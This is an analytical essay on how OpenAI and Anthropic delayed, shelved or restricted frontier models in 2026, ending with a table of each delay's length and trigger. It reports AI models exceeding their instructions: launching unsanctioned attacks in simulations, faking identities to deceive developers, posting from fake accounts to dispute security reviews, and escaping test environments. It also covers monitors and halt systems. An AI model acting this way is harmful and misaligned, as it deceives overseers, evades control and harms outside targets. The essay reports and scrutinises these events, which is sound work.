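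OpenAI had to drop the model a day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) also mentions signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which makes it less likely that the announcement was a publicity stunt. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects to a private company being the one to make it. Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm how badly the model had done or could have stopped its release.

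OpenAI was already selling a model with similar faults, GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

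If GPT-6.1 failed because it was worse than GPT-6, OpenAI had a useful check against its models getting worse, but it was comparing them with a model that was itself not very safe. A fixed limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions would be more demanding, and OpenAI would have to apply it to GPT-6 as well.

OpenAI kept the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and tried to fix the faults through further training. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving the model's predecessor. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in self-improvement. Its 2025 framework requires only High-standard security for the self-improvement rating.

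On November 18 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its stricter rules. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Before employees get it, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company examines the alerts from internal use, and outsiders test the most capable models. EconoTimes also describes a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. If that system becomes unavailable, the output of frontier research models stops too.

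OpenAI says that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases. But the post describes a sequence of reviews, which doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or OpenAI changed the standard. The same week, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments, and asked for an order requiring safeguards. A court may eventually force OpenAI to disclose more.

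### Anthropic's three delays in November

Amodei's essay of November 30 announced three separate delays, which some news reports treated as one. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not begun to train, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described it as a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model.

In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He said the delay was mainly to improve the security of Anthropic's model weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, he said, and Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied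 by January.

In the second delay, Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", Amodei wrote, until it could improve its classifiers against misuse, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He did not say how long the pause would last. Fable 5.2 had gone on sale on November 9, so either the pause began after that or Anthropic released that model during the pause.

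Anthropic also "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use", while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Amodei did not name the model or say how long the limits lasted. Limiting staff use was probably a real sacrifice, because Anthropic's models speed up its research. It also addressed the danger from internal use, which delaying a public release does not.

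Only the six-week delay to pretraining is described in enough detail to estimate how much it slows Anthropic down. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that smaller research projects continue, and that Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months.

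Six weeks is also short for the amount of work required. Anthropic's deadline for most of its planned security improvements is July 2027, so if it begins pretraining in January, it will start about six months before it expects to finish them. The early start is easier to defend because partly trained weights are worth less to a thief and the company can strengthen its defences during the run. But it would mean that Anthropic does not require those improvements to be complete before it starts, and the company has not said what it does require.

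One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether anyone could tell if the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another reader answered that someone inside would probably expose such a public false claim. METR's staff at Anthropic are well placed to see whether a large run has started. They would find it harder to establish what the company would have done otherwise, because its plans may have changed several times. A false statement about Anthropic's next product could also bring a lawsuit, because the company has just sold shares to the public.

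Mowshowitz doubts Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are hard to see. The summer's pause in training fits that description, because Anthropic's models had already broken into other organisations' systems and carrying on as before would have been hard to defend. The November delay is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices, if no incident prompted it.

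### Going ahead with a known gap

The same companies have also proceeded despite gaps they admitted. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it still had to improve its limits on outgoing data and its defences against more sophisticated insiders. In August 2026 it acknowledged that its security was not meant to stop states that combine several new software flaws, then released new models in September, October and November. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra after the UK institute's findings.

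Much less is public about the other large developers. Models from Google and Meta also escaped from internal test environments over the summer, according to Johnson, but neither company is known to have paused as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Google kept updating its Gemini models frequently. xAI had released Grok 4 in 2025 without the usual safety document. Jackson thinks companies trailing the leaders have huge incentives to push past safety concerns while the leaders wait. Some of the difference between developers may be in what they disclose, and comparing them by their public admissions will make the more open companies look worse.

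Some Chinese developers instead publish their models' weights, which gives up both weight security and the safeguards that run on a developer's own servers. After such a release, none of the delays described so far would be possible. Epoch AI estimates that open models are six to seven months behind in hacking, which suggests that one could match Mythos Preview by October or November 2026, although it may take longer because that model was ahead of the trend. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start that lasts, at most, until an open model matches it.

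### What set the length of each delay

| Delay | How long | What started it | What ended it, or would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview kept from the public | 63 days, until Fable 5 | Anthropic's judgement | Safeguards that Anthropic thought sufficient |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market | 20 days | US government | US government |
| OpenAI's Astra slowed | 27 days, until release | Written rule, applied in part | Stricter controls and a general description of the safeguards |
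| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | Alert from monitors | Repairs and no live internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not released | OpenAI's judgement of test results | A successor, after about seven weeks |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Anthropic's judgement | Anthropic being "satisfied" |
| General release of new Anthropic models | No date given | Anthropic's judgement | Better classifiers |

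Developers began most of these delays on their own judgement, which covered dangers that their written rules had missed. Anthropic's policy would have allowed it to sell Mythos Preview in April, and the threshold it declared met on November 10 did not require it to delay pretraining. In February its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. Nine months later the company delayed a training run unilaterally. That is consistent with Kaplan's statement, because Anthropic objected to binding itself in advance and can end the present delay whenever it likes.

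Only some of the delays ended when the developer met a stated standard, and none of those standards was precise enough for an outsider to apply. OpenAI came closest in August, when it described the isolation and testing that a research workload needed before it could resume. Anthropic has said that its classifiers must improve, but not by how much. Its automated system for finding jailbreaks gives it a repeatable test, so it could easily announce in advance how long that system must fail to break the classifiers before sales resume.

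The companies have also chosen to wait only for fixes they could make quickly. Engineers can improve a classifier, a sandbox or a monitor in weeks. SL4 security would probably take years, and nobody knows how long it will take to find good evidence that a model able to deceive its overseers is aligned. No developer has stopped to wait for either. The longest delay in the table is nine weeks, so these cases are weak evidence of what a company would do if its safeguards needed two years.

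### Whether rivals followed

Anthropic wants other companies to delay their models too, and Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether any would. OpenAI published its proposal for limits on superintelligence the same day but did not announce a matching delay. It is too early to treat this as a refusal, since a company can hardly reschedule a large training run within a week.

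The earlier cases are not encouraging. While GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra the month Anthropic had planned to start pretraining. Both companies paused training over the summer, but mainly in response to their own models' behaviour. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought OpenAI's safety problems had already slowed it by about as much as Anthropic had slowed. But OpenAI's two known training pauses total about 25 days, compared with 42 for Anthropic's delay, and OpenAI did not offer them in exchange for anything.

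Amodei does not want such delays to depend on companies for much longer. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable". He would, however, support a law that blocked the training and release of new models until their safeguards were ready. He prefers this to limiting the computing power that companies may use for research, because it gives a company that wants to resume a reason to build the safeguard. According to Johnson, he suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause was warranted. Under such a law, Anthropic's own satisfaction in January would not be enough to start the run.
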